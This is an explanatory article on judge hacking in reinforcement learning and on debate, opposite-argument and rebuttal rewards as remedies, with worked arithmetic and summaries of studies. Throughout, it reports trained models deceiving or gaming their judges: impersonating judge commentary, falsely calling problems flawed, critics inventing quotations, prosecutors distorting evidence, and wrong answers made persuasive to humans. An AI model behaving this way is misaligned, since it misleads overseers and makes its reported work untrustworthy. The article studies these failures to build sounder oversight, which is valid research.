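# Rewarding AI arguments only when they beat the opposite case: design, cost and gaming

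## Why rewarding a judge's approval can favour persuasion over truth

In reinforcement learning, a machine-learning system produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use this method late in the training of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. For some tasks, such as arithmetic or coding, a program can score the output by comparing it with a known result or running tests on it. For many others no such program exists, so developers have a judge, either a person or another language model, score the output.

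Judges make mistakes, so rewarding their approval can reward a wrong answer that comes with a persuasive case. Under some proposed remedies, developers would reward an argument only if it does better than an equally strong case for the opposite answer, or only if the judge still agrees after a rebuttal.

### From a verdict to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained is called the policy. People first compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, since asking a person about every output would cost too much. Finally, the policy produces many outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards those that scored well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three easily confused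 quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score, and developers hope that approval and correctness will rise with it.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces human raters with a language model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version from Google DeepMind. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, receives a competition-style mathematics problem, reasons in a section the judge cannot see, and writes a visible solution ending in a final answer. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem and the solution and votes on whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times independently and the average becomes the reward, so six favourable votes give 0.75. The judge stays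 the same while the policy changes. The researchers have the correct answers (the ground truth) but use them only for measurement, because nobody has them in the cases where one would want an AI judge.

In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why developers would accept a fallible judge. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and no person can check that quickly. They expect developers to use current models to score the next generation during training, so the judge would usually be weaker than the model it scores.

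### When convincing pays better than being right

A little arithmetic shows where the trouble starts. Suppose the policy answers correctly with probability *a*, and the judge accepts a correct answer with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*. The policy's expected reward is

*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

With *a* = 0.6, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, the reward is 0.66. If the policy gets better at the task and *a* rises to 0.7, the reward rises to 0.72. If the policy instead gets better at making its wrong answers convincing and *f* rises to 0.45, the reward also rises to 0.72. The algorithm can't distinguish these changes, so it will reinforce whichever appears more often in the policy's attempts.

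The policy's incentive to be right depends entirely on the gap between *t* and *f*. The gap is wide while the judge can spot most of the policy's errors. If the policy becomes more capable than the judge, it makes errors that the judge misses, so *f* rises and the incentive weakens. If *f* reaches *t*, a correct answer earns no more reward than a wrong one. The problem is worst on hard tasks, because on easy ones the policy is nearly always right and has few wrong answers to make persuasive.

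A landlord who pays a handyman for every damp patch that disappears from a ceiling will get some pipes mended, but will soon get many patches painted over too, because painting is quicker and looks the same from the floor. Researchers call this judge hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing better work. A clean ceiling then stops being evidence of a sound pipe. That loss of meaning is called Goodharting, after an adage that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

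Gao and his co-authors trained small reward models to imitate a larger one that stood in for human raters. As they optimised against the small models, the larger model's score first rose and then fell. This happened both under reinforcement learning and under best-of-N, which means sampling N outputs and keeping the one the small model scores highest. Later work with newer models suggests that extra data raises the peak only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) increased the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model from 600 to 300,000. The best true score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, a quantity that rises by only about 40 per cent over that range. Their "true" score again came from a large model, and they tested best-of-N and an idealised version of reinforcement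 learning, so the result does not carry over directly to human raters or full training runs.

In the best-known experiment with human judges, by Wen and colleagues, evaluators had three to ten minutes per item. After the model was trained with RLHF, they accepted its wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often in programming, although correctness had barely improved. However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories so short that the policy lacked the information to answer some 86 to 88 per cent of the reading questions. The reward model never saw the story at all. When they reran one setting with full stories, a newer model and a few smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49 to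 72 per cent and the hacking disappeared. The hacking also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, though accuracy then stayed near chance.

They did not repeat the human study, and they accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original reading task is close to the extreme case in the arithmetic above, where the policy cannot be right and the scorer cannot check, so the policy can improve little except its persuasiveness. How large the effect would be in a well-built pipeline with human raters remains unsettled.

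The evidence is stronger for AI judges. When Kenton and colleagues trained their policy without an opponent, the reward kept climbing while accuracy peaked and then declined. The judge could solve about 66 per cent of the problems on its own. The policy began slightly below that and soon passed it, then picked up habits unrelated to mathematics, such as declaring a problem flawed or inserting commentary written as if by the judge. This impersonation appeared in about 90 per cent of cases 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all cases by 60 per cent. Over the run, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

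Other experiments had similar results, with some variation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a small off-the-shelf judge's scores rose quickly during training, while a much larger model's scores for the same policies showed only limited improvement. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model trained on its own verdicts about school-level mathematics. In the first of five runs, its pass rate rose from 65 to 81 per cent while its accuracy fell slightly, from 24.2 to 23.4 per cent. A second, unrelated judge also accepted far more of the wrong answers than before, which suggests that the policy had not just learned one judge's quirks. However, the pass rate rose in only three of the five runs.

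Some of this unevenness may come from chance in what the policy happens to try. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures hacking as the rise, since the start of training, in the share of outputs that are wrong by ground truth but accepted by the judge. This excludes the judge's initial errors. One control used a judge built to accept any answer without the usual box around it. A policy seeded with unboxed answers began to exploit the flaw at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. An unseeded policy produced only five such answers in 76,800 samples and never exploited it. A judge can therefore look sound in a training run simply because the policy never found its weakness.

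### Consultancy and debate

In most of these runs, the judge heard one model argue for one answer with no opponent, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. The unopposed policy in the DeepMind experiment comes close to this, since the only argument the judge reads is the policy's own solution.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding an opponent as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Two agents see a question, state their answers, which may be the same, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bob leads because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob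 replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge does not need to have thought of passports, because each agent gains by pointing out problems that defeat the other's answer.

The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an opponent lowers the acceptance of wrong answers more than that of right ones, which reopens the gap between *t* and *f*. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question for each setting. They concede that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive, but they reply that the opponent will point out the deception. This requires agents of about equal strength, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute, so they suggest using a single model for both roles.

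Kenton and colleagues use a variant in which a proposer gives a solution and a critic argues that it is wrong. The critic earns whatever share of the judge's votes the proposer loses. The judge stayed reliable for much longer than it did without a critic, but the researchers had to cap the length of the critiques to stop the critic from hacking the judge too.

### The counterfactual question

A judge who agrees with a one-sided case may be responding to the merits of the answer or to the skill of the advocate. One way to tell which is to ask whether an equally good case for the opposite answer would have convinced the judge just as easily.

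Suppose a judge reads a case for "yes" and reaches a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.85 in "yes". A fresh copy of the same judge reads an equally skilful case for "no" and reaches a credence of 0.80 in "no". Either side can apparently persuade the judge on this question, so the 0.85 carries little information. It would be much more informative if the case for "no" had produced a credence of only 0.20 in "no". The margin is the difference between the two credences, which is 0.05 in the first example and 0.65 in the second. This test is called an opposite-argument check. A rebuttal check addresses the same problem within one exchange by scoring an answer on the judge's verdict after a rebuttal and ignoring the verdict before it.

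Both checks depend on each side arguing with equal skill, effort and space. A poorly argued case for "no" would inflate the margin for "yes" whichever answer is true. Having the judge compare answers doesn't by itself prevent gaming either. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge choose between two separately generated solutions, the policy hacked the judge faster than when it saw only one. With a pairwise judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the policy learned to redefine the user's request to fit its own response and to praise that response repeatedly. Neither setup included an argument for the opposite answer or an attack on the answer being judged.

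Asking the counterfactual question does not expose every error. A judge who already holds a false belief is easier to convince of it than of the truth, even when both sides argue equally well, so the margin will favour the falsehood. Irving and colleagues list this among their reasons to worry about debate, since people tend to judge arguments by their prior beliefs.

### Scoring, deciding and training

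An auditor can test a finished argument against the opposite case to find out how far to trust the judge's agreement. A judge can use the same test to reach a decision, by hearing both cases before giving a verdict. A developer can use the test result as the reward, so that every result changes the policy. The remedy for judge hacking requires this last use.

A test needs to be much more robust to serve as a training reward than as an auditing tool. If an auditor's test has a flaw, it misleads at a rate that stays the same as long as nobody optimises against it. In training, every update moves the policy towards whatever passes, even if it passes because of the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless the process includes something to prevent it. Good results with auditors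 or judges are therefore weak evidence that a test will hold up as a reward. Poor results may mislead too. Kenton and colleagues found that the main benefit of debate emerged over the course of training, after earlier experiments on judges alone had given mixed results.

The exchange also serves a different purpose in the DeepMind scheme. The user receives only the proposer's first answer, and the developers discard the critique and any later turns. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, and consider the scheme to be working correctly as long as the proposer's first answers become more accurate. Someone reading the exchange to make up their own mind could hardly take the same view.

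## How the two checks become reward signals

A check used as a reward has to run unattended many thousands of times and give each output a single score. A developer therefore has to settle details that an auditor can leave open, such as who writes the opposing case and whether that writer is rewarded for writing it well.

### The margin as a reward

The opposite-argument check is easiest to specify for a question with two possible answers, A and B. If the policy answers A, scoring works as follows.

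1. The policy writes the strongest case it can for A, within a fixed length.
2. The same policy writes the strongest case it can for B, under the same limit and in a separate context, so that it does not see the case for A.
3. The judge reads the question and the case for A and reports its credence in A. Call this *p*.
4. A fresh copy of the judge reads the question and the case for B and reports its credence in B. Call this *q*.
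5. The answer A earns the margin, *p* − *q*.

The invented judge from the earlier example reaches 0.85 after the case for A and 0.80 after the case for B, so the reward for answering A is the difference, 0.05. If the judge reached only 0.30 after the case for B, the reward would be 0.55. A reward for plain approval would be 0.85 in both situations.

The two credences can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate readings. Within one reading, the credences in A and B must add up to 1, so a judge at 0.80 in B is at 0.20 in A. Averaging the two readings gives a credence in A of (0.85 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.525, and the margin is always twice that average minus 1. Plain credulity doesn't change the margin. If the judge adds 0.2, for example, to its credence in whichever side it has just read, *p* and *q* rise by the same amount.

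The judge's starting opinion does not cancel in this way. If *s* is its credence in A before it reads anything, then

*p* − *q* = (2*s* − 1) + [(*p* − *s*) − (*q* − (1 − *s*))]

Here 2*s* − 1 is the judge's initial lean towards A, and the square bracket is how much further the case for A moved the judge than the case for B did. With *s* = 0.7, the margin of 0.05 is the sum of a lean of 0.40 and a difference in movement of −0.35. The judge ended slightly on A's side even though B's case moved it much more. A developer could reward only the difference in movement, which would remove the influence of the judge's prejudices but also of anything it correctly believed beforehand.

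Small margins are also hard to measure. Kenton and colleagues took their judge's credence from eight yes-or-no votes, so it could only move in steps of 0.125. If the votes were independent, a margin between two such credences of about 0.8 would have a standard error of roughly 0.19, and a true margin of 0.05 would often come out negative. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, instead fine-tuned a GPT-4-Turbo judge on human verdicts and read its credence from the probability it gave to each debater's name, because asking the original model to state a number had produced overconfident answers.

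If the case for B got the same reward as the case for A, the policy could raise its reward by arguing badly for B. A designer therefore has to leave the case for B out of training or give it the opposite reward, *q* − *p*.

Subtracting *q* matters only when the policy chooses which answer to give. Reinforcement learning usually compares several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the developer tells the policy to argue for A, nothing it writes affects *q*, so the subtraction lowers every score by the same amount on average and doesn't change the ranking. When the policy does choose, the subtraction can change the gap between answers. In the example, the margin gives 0.05 for choosing A and −0.05 for choosing B, while plain approval would give 0.85 and 0.80. Both rewards favour A, but the gap is twice as wide with the margin.

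A threshold makes a bigger difference, because an argument then earns a reward only when it clearly beats the opposite case. Suppose the developer gives no reward unless the margin exceeds 0.3. The policy then learns nothing from the question on which the judge reached 0.85 and 0.80, since neither answer can earn a reward, but A still earns one on the question where the judge reached 0.85 and 0.30.

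### Three kinds of consultancy

Arnesen and colleagues call the average of two one-sided readings ensembled consultancy. They studied debate on multiple-choice questions about short stories, where the debaters could read the story and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. They compared three versions of consultancy because they wanted tougher baselines than the usual one.

In single consultancy, the researchers assign a model an answer, which is correct half of the time. The model gives two speeches for that answer, and the judge reports its credence. Ensembled consultancy runs two single consultancies on the same question, one for each answer, and averages the results. Double consultancy shows both sets of speeches to one judge, who gives one verdict. That verdict can differ from the ensembled average because the judge can notice that one case deals with a passage the other leaves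 out. Debate also lets each side respond to the other's opening speech, so the gap between debate and double consultancy measures what refutation contributes.

The researchers used ensembling because their judge, before fine-tuning, agreed with the consultant 72 per cent of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Having the judge also read the case for the opposite answer should correct this kind of error, whether it comes from the judge's habit of agreeing or from a consultant that has learned to mislead. It should also help if the judge is unsure about most questions but sometimes reads an argument for the right answer that is stronger than any that could be made for the wrong one.

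This work used ensembled and double consultancy as evaluation methods. The researchers trained their consultant only to win single consultancies, then changed how its arguments were presented to the judge. The results are therefore evidence of how well a judge decides after hearing both sides, but provide little evidence of what a policy would learn if trained on the ensembled score.

### Paying for what survives a rebuttal

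For the rebuttal check, the policy first acts as proposer, giving an answer and arguing for it. It then acts as critic, reads what the proposer wrote and writes a rebuttal. The proposer's reward is the credence the judge gives its answer after reading the whole exchange.

In another invented example, the judge would have scored an answer at 0.85 before the rebuttal. If the score falls to 0.35 after the rebuttal, the reward is 0.35, and if it falls only to 0.80, the reward is 0.80. The developer does not need to collect the earlier score, because the reward doesn't depend on it. Rewarding answers for a small drop would be a mistake, because an answer scored at 0.20 both before and after the rebuttal would get a high reward despite deserving little.

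The critic in this check reads the case it is attacking, whereas the writer of the case for B does not see the opposing case. A critic can also win by casting doubt, without supporting any alternative. The rebuttal check is therefore usable where nobody can say what the alternative would be, but a critic may also defeat a correct answer by raising difficulties that the judge cannot resolve.

Kenton and colleagues also reward the critic. The proposer's reward, *r*, is the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic gets 1 − *r*. In the invented example, the critic would get 0.65 for the damaging rebuttal and 0.20 for the weak one. The two rewards always add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls. Game theorists call this a constant-sum game. Its incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game, where the rewards add up to 0, because adding a constant to a player's rewards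 does not change which move is best.

Some penalties are not part of that sum. A player whose hidden reasoning has the wrong format gets −1 instead of its reward, and a critique that runs over its word limit loses an amount proportional to the excess.

The judge decides only whether the proposer's final answer is correct and ignores the quality of the reasoning. This makes the judge's work harder, because a critic who finds a real flaw in a proof has not yet shown that the answer is wrong, and the judge may have to work out the answer itself. The researchers concede that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that the judge should need to check only one disputed step.

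Because one model plays both roles, training needs a way to credit individual turns. For each exchange, the procedure picks one turn at random, keeps everything before it fixed, samples several versions of that turn and compares their rewards. About half of each batch trains the model as proposer, and the rest trains it as critic.

The reward can override the critic's instructions. The researchers tried one prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws, and another that told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. By the end of training, both critics attacked nearly every solution and picked at ambiguities in the wording of the problem. A designer who wants a fair-minded critic therefore has to reward it for being fair.

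In the debates of Arnesen and colleagues, the reward for each speech is the confidence the judge is expected to have in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. The researchers estimated this by playing the debate out. The reward for an opening speech therefore reflects how much of its effect remains after the opponent has spoken. They also tried using the logarithm of the judge's confidence, or of the corresponding odds, as the reward. Models trained on these versions won 41 and 42 per cent of their debates against a model trained on the confidence itself. Because win rates measure persuasiveness, this comparison does not show which reward best promotes truth.

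### Paying for a change of mind

A developer can also reward an argument for how far it moves a belief. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in games built from trials held at London's Central Criminal Court between 1674 and 1913. A larger Qwen model played the juror and reported its belief in conviction after each of three messages. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final belief minus its initial belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. This resembles a margin, but it doesn't compare the prosecutor's argument with the opposite case.

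The juror's initial belief was fixed in advance, at 0.5 for a neutral juror and 0.1 for a stubborn one, so subtracting it from the final belief did not change which arguments scored best. Nobody spoke for the defence. During training against the stubborn juror, the smaller of the two main models raised its average shift in the juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86, out of a possible 0.9, while its claims with no basis in the evidence rose from about one per game to more than six. Distorting the evidence and pressing the juror to change its mind were among the tactics most strongly associated with a high final belief. Honest logical argument was also associated with it, and the reward did not distinguish between the two kinds of tactic.

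*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes rewarding arguments for moving a prediction in either direction. For a yes-or-no question, a predictor estimates the credence in "yes" that a human judge will hold at the end of the procedure. An adversary then writes an argument intended to move that estimate as far as possible, up or down. The predictor makes a new estimate that takes the argument into account, and the two repeat this until the estimates stop changing. The human then reads all the arguments and states a final credence. The predictor scores well if its estimates were close to that final credence, and the adversary scores well if its arguments changed the estimate by a large amount.

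To continue with invented numbers, suppose the predictor's estimate starts at 0.85. The adversary finds an objection that lowers it to 0.35, earning 0.50, and then a good reply to its own objection that raises it to 0.80, earning another 0.45. If nothing else the adversary can write moves the estimate, the procedure stops. Hubinger compares the estimate to the price in a prediction market, where someone who can change the odds of an event can profit from the difference between the old and new prices. An estimate that no longer moves suggests that no remaining argument would change the human's mind.

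The scheme works only if the adversary cares solely about its reward for the current step. In the example it received 0.95 for moving the estimate by 0.05 overall, so an adversary that planned ahead would gain by misleading first and correcting afterwards. Hubinger worries that such an adversary would give out information in small pieces to collect more reward over time. He calls the required short-sightedness myopia, and thinks it is easier to verify for single steps than for whole episodes. A commenter on the post argued separately that an adversary gets no reward when the predictor gives the right answer at once, so it might do better by arguing unpredictably, in which case the procedure would not settle on the truth.

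Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a version of the loop without training any model. One language model played both the predictor and the adversary on questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The loop stopped after ten estimates, or once the last three lay within 0.2 of one another. The second condition is loose, since estimates of 0.80, 0.72 and 0.64 satisfy it while still falling. Averaged over the Qwen models, the final judgement was right 6 to 10 percentage points more often than the initial one, depending on the dataset. For the GPT and Llama models, the average change ranged from about −1 to +5 points. No separate judge supplied a final credence and no model received a reward, so these results show what a model gains by arguing with itself but don't test Hubinger's incentives.

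### Grading a scheme when the answer is known

A developer choosing between such schemes would like to know how strongly each one favours the truth. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure this with the agent score difference, which is what an agent earns by arguing for the true answer minus what it earns by arguing for the false one:

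agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the judge's credence in the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the judge's credence in the false answer after an agent has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

The logarithm becomes infinite when a credence reaches zero, so in practice the researchers prefer a version based on squared errors. Most of its terms cancel, leaving 2 × [*p*(true) − *p*(false)], which is twice the true answer's margin over the false one. In the earlier example, if A is true, the score is 0.10 when B's case reaches 0.80 and 1.10 when it reaches only 0.30. If B is true, the scores are −0.10 and −1.10.

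The researchers prefer this measure to the judge's accuracy, which earlier debate experiments had used. To show why, they describe a deliberately silly scheme in which the agent picks an answer and the judge always believes it. The judge would be right most of the time because current models mostly tell the truth. But a lying agent would earn exactly as much as a truthful one, so the agent score difference would be zero.

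The agent score difference cannot serve as the reward, because computing it requires knowing which answer is true, and a developer who knows that can reward the true answer directly. The margin takes its sign from the answer the policy chooses, so it can be computed on any question, including those where the policy and the judge are both wrong. The agent score difference is useful in trials on questions with known answers, where developers can use it to decide whether a scheme is worth using on questions whose answers are unknown. Even in these trials, the researchers have to instruct current models to argue honestly or dishonestly, and they assume that the models can imitate both reasonably well.

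They tested the squared-error version of the measure on 100 school-level mathematics problems, with a small GPT-4o model as judge. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. Propaganda, their stand-in for RLHF, in which the judge reads a single one-sided argument, scored 1.229. A judge who ignored the agent scored 1.235, so on these problems rewarding an agent for winning approval with a one-sided argument gave it no more reason to be truthful than rewarding it for agreeing with what the judge already thought. Consultancy in which the judge could question the consultant scored much lower, at 0.28 to 0.37. The trial was small, and an average can hide questions on which lying is rewarded, so the researchers suggest that later work look at the worst cases.

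### What a designer has to settle

Anyone building one of these rewards has to decide who writes the other side, whether the sides are assigned or chosen, who speaks last, what counts as the opposite case, and which turn reaches the user. Two further designs show how much these choices can vary.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic choose whether to agree or disagree with the proposer's answer, and both can win or lose. They tested this for labelling answers but did not train on it. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) have one policy answer a question, argue against its own answer in a separate context, then rule on that argument and answer again. A program scores the answers and the ruling against a reference answer, so this design needs an answer key instead of a judge.

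| Design | Who writes the other side | How the sides are set | Last word before the verdict | What stays in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | The same policy, trained as critic | The proposer chooses; the critic earns by opposing | Critic, or proposer in a longer version | The proposer's first answer |
| Arnesen and colleagues (debate) | A copy of the same model | Assigned | Both speak at once | The judge's verdict |
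| Elasky and colleagues | The same model as critic | Each chooses | Both speak at once | A label for the proposer's answer |
| Hubinger | A separate adversary, trained | The adversary pushes either way | Adversary | The predictor |
| Abbasloo and Cheng | The same policy, untrained in this role | The critic always opposes | The answering role | A model that answers in one pass |

Most of these designs use a single model for both sides, since that is the simplest way to match their strength. Abbasloo and Cheng explain that if an outside opponent is too weak, the policy can dismiss it without thinking, and if it is too strong, the policy does best by always giving in. A pairing that starts balanced also becomes unbalanced as the policy improves. When Kenton and colleagues tried critics that did not change during training, the results were no better than with no critic.

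Designers disagree about whether to train the critic. Abbasloo and Cheng never reward the opposing turn, so that the policy cannot learn to write weak objections to its own answers. The objections can still change, because training the policy to answer better updates the same weights that write them. Kenton and colleagues do train the critic. Its reward and its opponent's add up to a constant, which gives it an incentive to keep attacking.

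Assigning sides regularly requires someone to argue for a falsehood. Elasky and colleagues object that this makes consultancy look worse than it is, since a consultant has to defend answers it would never have given, so they compare debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its own answer. Letting a critic agree also creates a problem, because both roles can then win by agreeing and the game is no longer constant-sum. When Kenton and colleagues allowed draws, training went no better than it had without a critic.

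Abbasloo and Cheng give a further reason for a critic that always objects. If the critic objected only when the policy was wrong, the policy could tell it was wrong from the objection alone and would never have to judge whether the objection was sound. This problem does not arise in the same form with the margin, because the policy chooses its answer but must write a case for each answer whatever it believes.

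A critic who speaks last can make claims that nobody has a chance to answer. Kenton and colleagues saw this when they weakened their judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. They then let the proposer reply, giving the reply the same reward as the original solution, and the judge's verdicts stayed more reliable during training. The extra turn did not help with the standard judge. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that removing the rebuttal speeches made no measurable difference to the judge, but they measured this only at test time.

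The opposite case is obvious for a yes-or-no question but much less so for other questions. A mathematics problem, for example, has one right answer and any number of wrong ones. Arnesen and colleagues used the wrong option that human annotators had marked as the most tempting, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had a model write plausible wrong solutions. Both methods require the answer key. Without one, a developer could take the rival from the policy's own attempts, for instance its second most common answer. If the answer and its rival are both wrong, the margin will still favour one of them.

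Open-ended work has no single opposite to argue for. Kenton and colleagues give the example of code that should be maintainable as well as pass its tests. A developer can turn such a task into a yes-or-no question about the output, such as whether the code is easy to maintain, and have the policy argue both sides. Alternatively, a critic can attack the output without defending an opposite, as in the rebuttal check. Hubinger extends his scheme by having the predictor assign probabilities to a range of possible written answers and rewarding the adversary for shifting those probabilities. He counts this as an advantage over debate, which compares only the two most convincing positions. For grading schemes on such tasks, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest replacing "true" and "false" with a quality rating for each possible output, but these ratings would also need a source.

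The last decision is which turn reaches the user. In Hubinger's scheme, the predictor and the adversary are separate models, so the developer can discard the adversary and give the user only the predictor, which reports what the human would come to believe. A developer who trains one policy in both roles can leave the critic's turn out of the product, but the user's model still keeps what it learned by arguing against correct answers.

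## What theory predicts when the checks are optimised

A simple model of the judge helps list the ways a policy can raise its score when a developer uses either check as a reward. The model is only an illustration, and its quantities are invented.

### Four ways to raise the margin

The model uses log-odds instead of credences. The log-odds of a credence *p* are log [*p* / (1 − *p*)], which is 0 for a credence of 0.5, about 1.4 for 0.8 and about −1.4 for 0.2. They are convenient because separate influences on a belief simply add up. Suppose the judge ends with these log-odds:

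- for A, after the case for A: *e* + *s*(A)
- for B, after the case for B: −*e* + *s*(B)

Here *e* is the net evidence for A as the judge perceives it, which counts equally against B. The terms *s*(A) and *s*(B) stand for rhetorical skill, meaning how far each case moves the judge beyond the evidence. The difference between the two lines is

2*e* + [*s*(A) − *s*(B)]

If both sides argue with equal skill, the bracket is zero and only the evidence remains. The judge who reached 0.85 for A and 0.80 for B had log-odds of 1.73 and 1.39. With equal skill, *e* is about 0.17, so the evidence alone would give a credence of 0.54 in A, and nearly all of the judge's confidence came from the advocacy. In the other example, where the case for B produced a credence of only 0.30 in B, *e* is about 1.29, which corresponds to a credence of 0.78 in A.

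When both sides are equally skilled, a margin measured in credences has the same sign as *e*, but it shrinks as they become more persuasive. With *e* = 0.5, the margin is 0.24 if both have a skill of 0 and 0.02 if both have a skill of 4. A policy that learned to argue better for both sides would therefore clear a fixed threshold less often, even though the evidence had not changed. Measuring the margin as a difference in log-odds avoids this.

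Equal skill does nothing about errors inside *e*. Split *e* into *t*, the net evidence as a careful and unbiased reader would weigh it, and *b*, whatever the judge's own biases add. The difference becomes

2*t* + 2*b* + [*s*(A) − *s*(B)]

Suppose the evidence favours B, with *t* = −0.5, but the judge leans towards A, with *b* = 0.8. With perfectly matched advocates, the difference is 0.6 in favour of A, and the policy gets a reward for the wrong answer. Subtracting the judge's initial lean would not remove the part of *b* that comes from misreading evidence, such as trusting any argument that contains a formula.

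A policy that chooses its own answer can therefore raise the score in four ways:

- It can give better answers, which raises *t*.
- It can argue more persuasively for the answer it has chosen, which raises *s*(A).
- It can argue less well for the other answer, which lowers *s*(B).
- It can choose answers that suit the judge's biases, which raises *b*.

The developer wants to reward only evidence. When the reward is plain approval, *e* + *s*(A), a unit of rhetoric raises it as much as a unit of evidence. Under the margin, evidence counts twice as much as rhetoric even when the two sides are unequal, and rhetoric adds nothing when they are equal. Bias, however, raises both rewards as much as evidence does. If a judge tends to accept whole-number answers to mathematics problems, a policy that cannot solve a problem will do best by giving a whole number. On questions too hard for the policy,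 exploiting such a bias may be the only way to improve its score.

The model assumes that the judge sees the same evidence in both readings. In practice, each advocate chooses what to show, so *s* includes both what the advocate leaves out and how it phrases the rest.

### What changes when a critic replies

For the rebuttal check, let *s*(C) be the critic's rhetorical skill and *d* the damage done by flaws that the critic finds and the judge understands. The judge's log-odds for A after the exchange are

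*e* + *s*(A) − *s*(C) − *d*

With equal skill, this leaves *e* − *d*. The judge's biases are still part of *e*, but the critic can now counter them, for instance by showing that the formula the judge trusted does not apply. Nobody can do this in the opposite-argument check.

The four routes remain, with a poor critic replacing a poor case for B. The policy also gains a fifth route, giving wrong answers whose flaws are hard to find or explain in the space allowed, so that *d* stays small. Correct answers can have the reverse problem if an objection is easy to raise but slow to answer.

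*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contains formal examples of this imbalance. In one, an honest debater has to reveal a certain number of facts to prove the answer, while the opponent only has to avoid revealing them. The honest side therefore fails if the debate ends too soon. In another, the dishonest debater raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix. The honest debater must spend a turn on the fix, and the opponent can repeat the trick until the judge runs out of patience and decides on a first impression. In both examples, the question favours one side even if the debaters are equally skilled.

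### Why truth might win at equilibrium

In the model, the judge's perception of the evidence is mostly fixed. Debate theorists hope to improve it by having the debaters reduce a question the judge assesses badly to a much smaller one the judge can assess well. Their results concern equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues hoped that at every equilibrium of their game, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could.

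They supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. They replaced the human judge with a program that can only do quick calculations. On its own, the program can answer only easy questions. With one adviser, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with a jigsaw puzzle. With two opponents who take turns, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

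Suppose, for example, that the judge can test whether a single number is prime but cannot count all the primes below a million. The proposer states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the critic says which half. The proposer then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds one number is left, and the judge tests it. An honest proposer cannot lose, and a lying one loses as long as the critic picks a half with a wrong count every time.

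The proof assumes that both players have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistake on the last step. Irving and colleagues called the result only an analogy, since real training produces play that is at best close to optimal. They hoped that debaters near the equilibrium would sometimes miss an argument but would not try to mislead, and admitted that this was "far from a solid argument". They also noted that a debate follows a single line of argument, while many judgements depend on weighing several. Letting a critic challenge one item in a summary of the evidence works well if the items simply add up, but they did not know whether it works in general.

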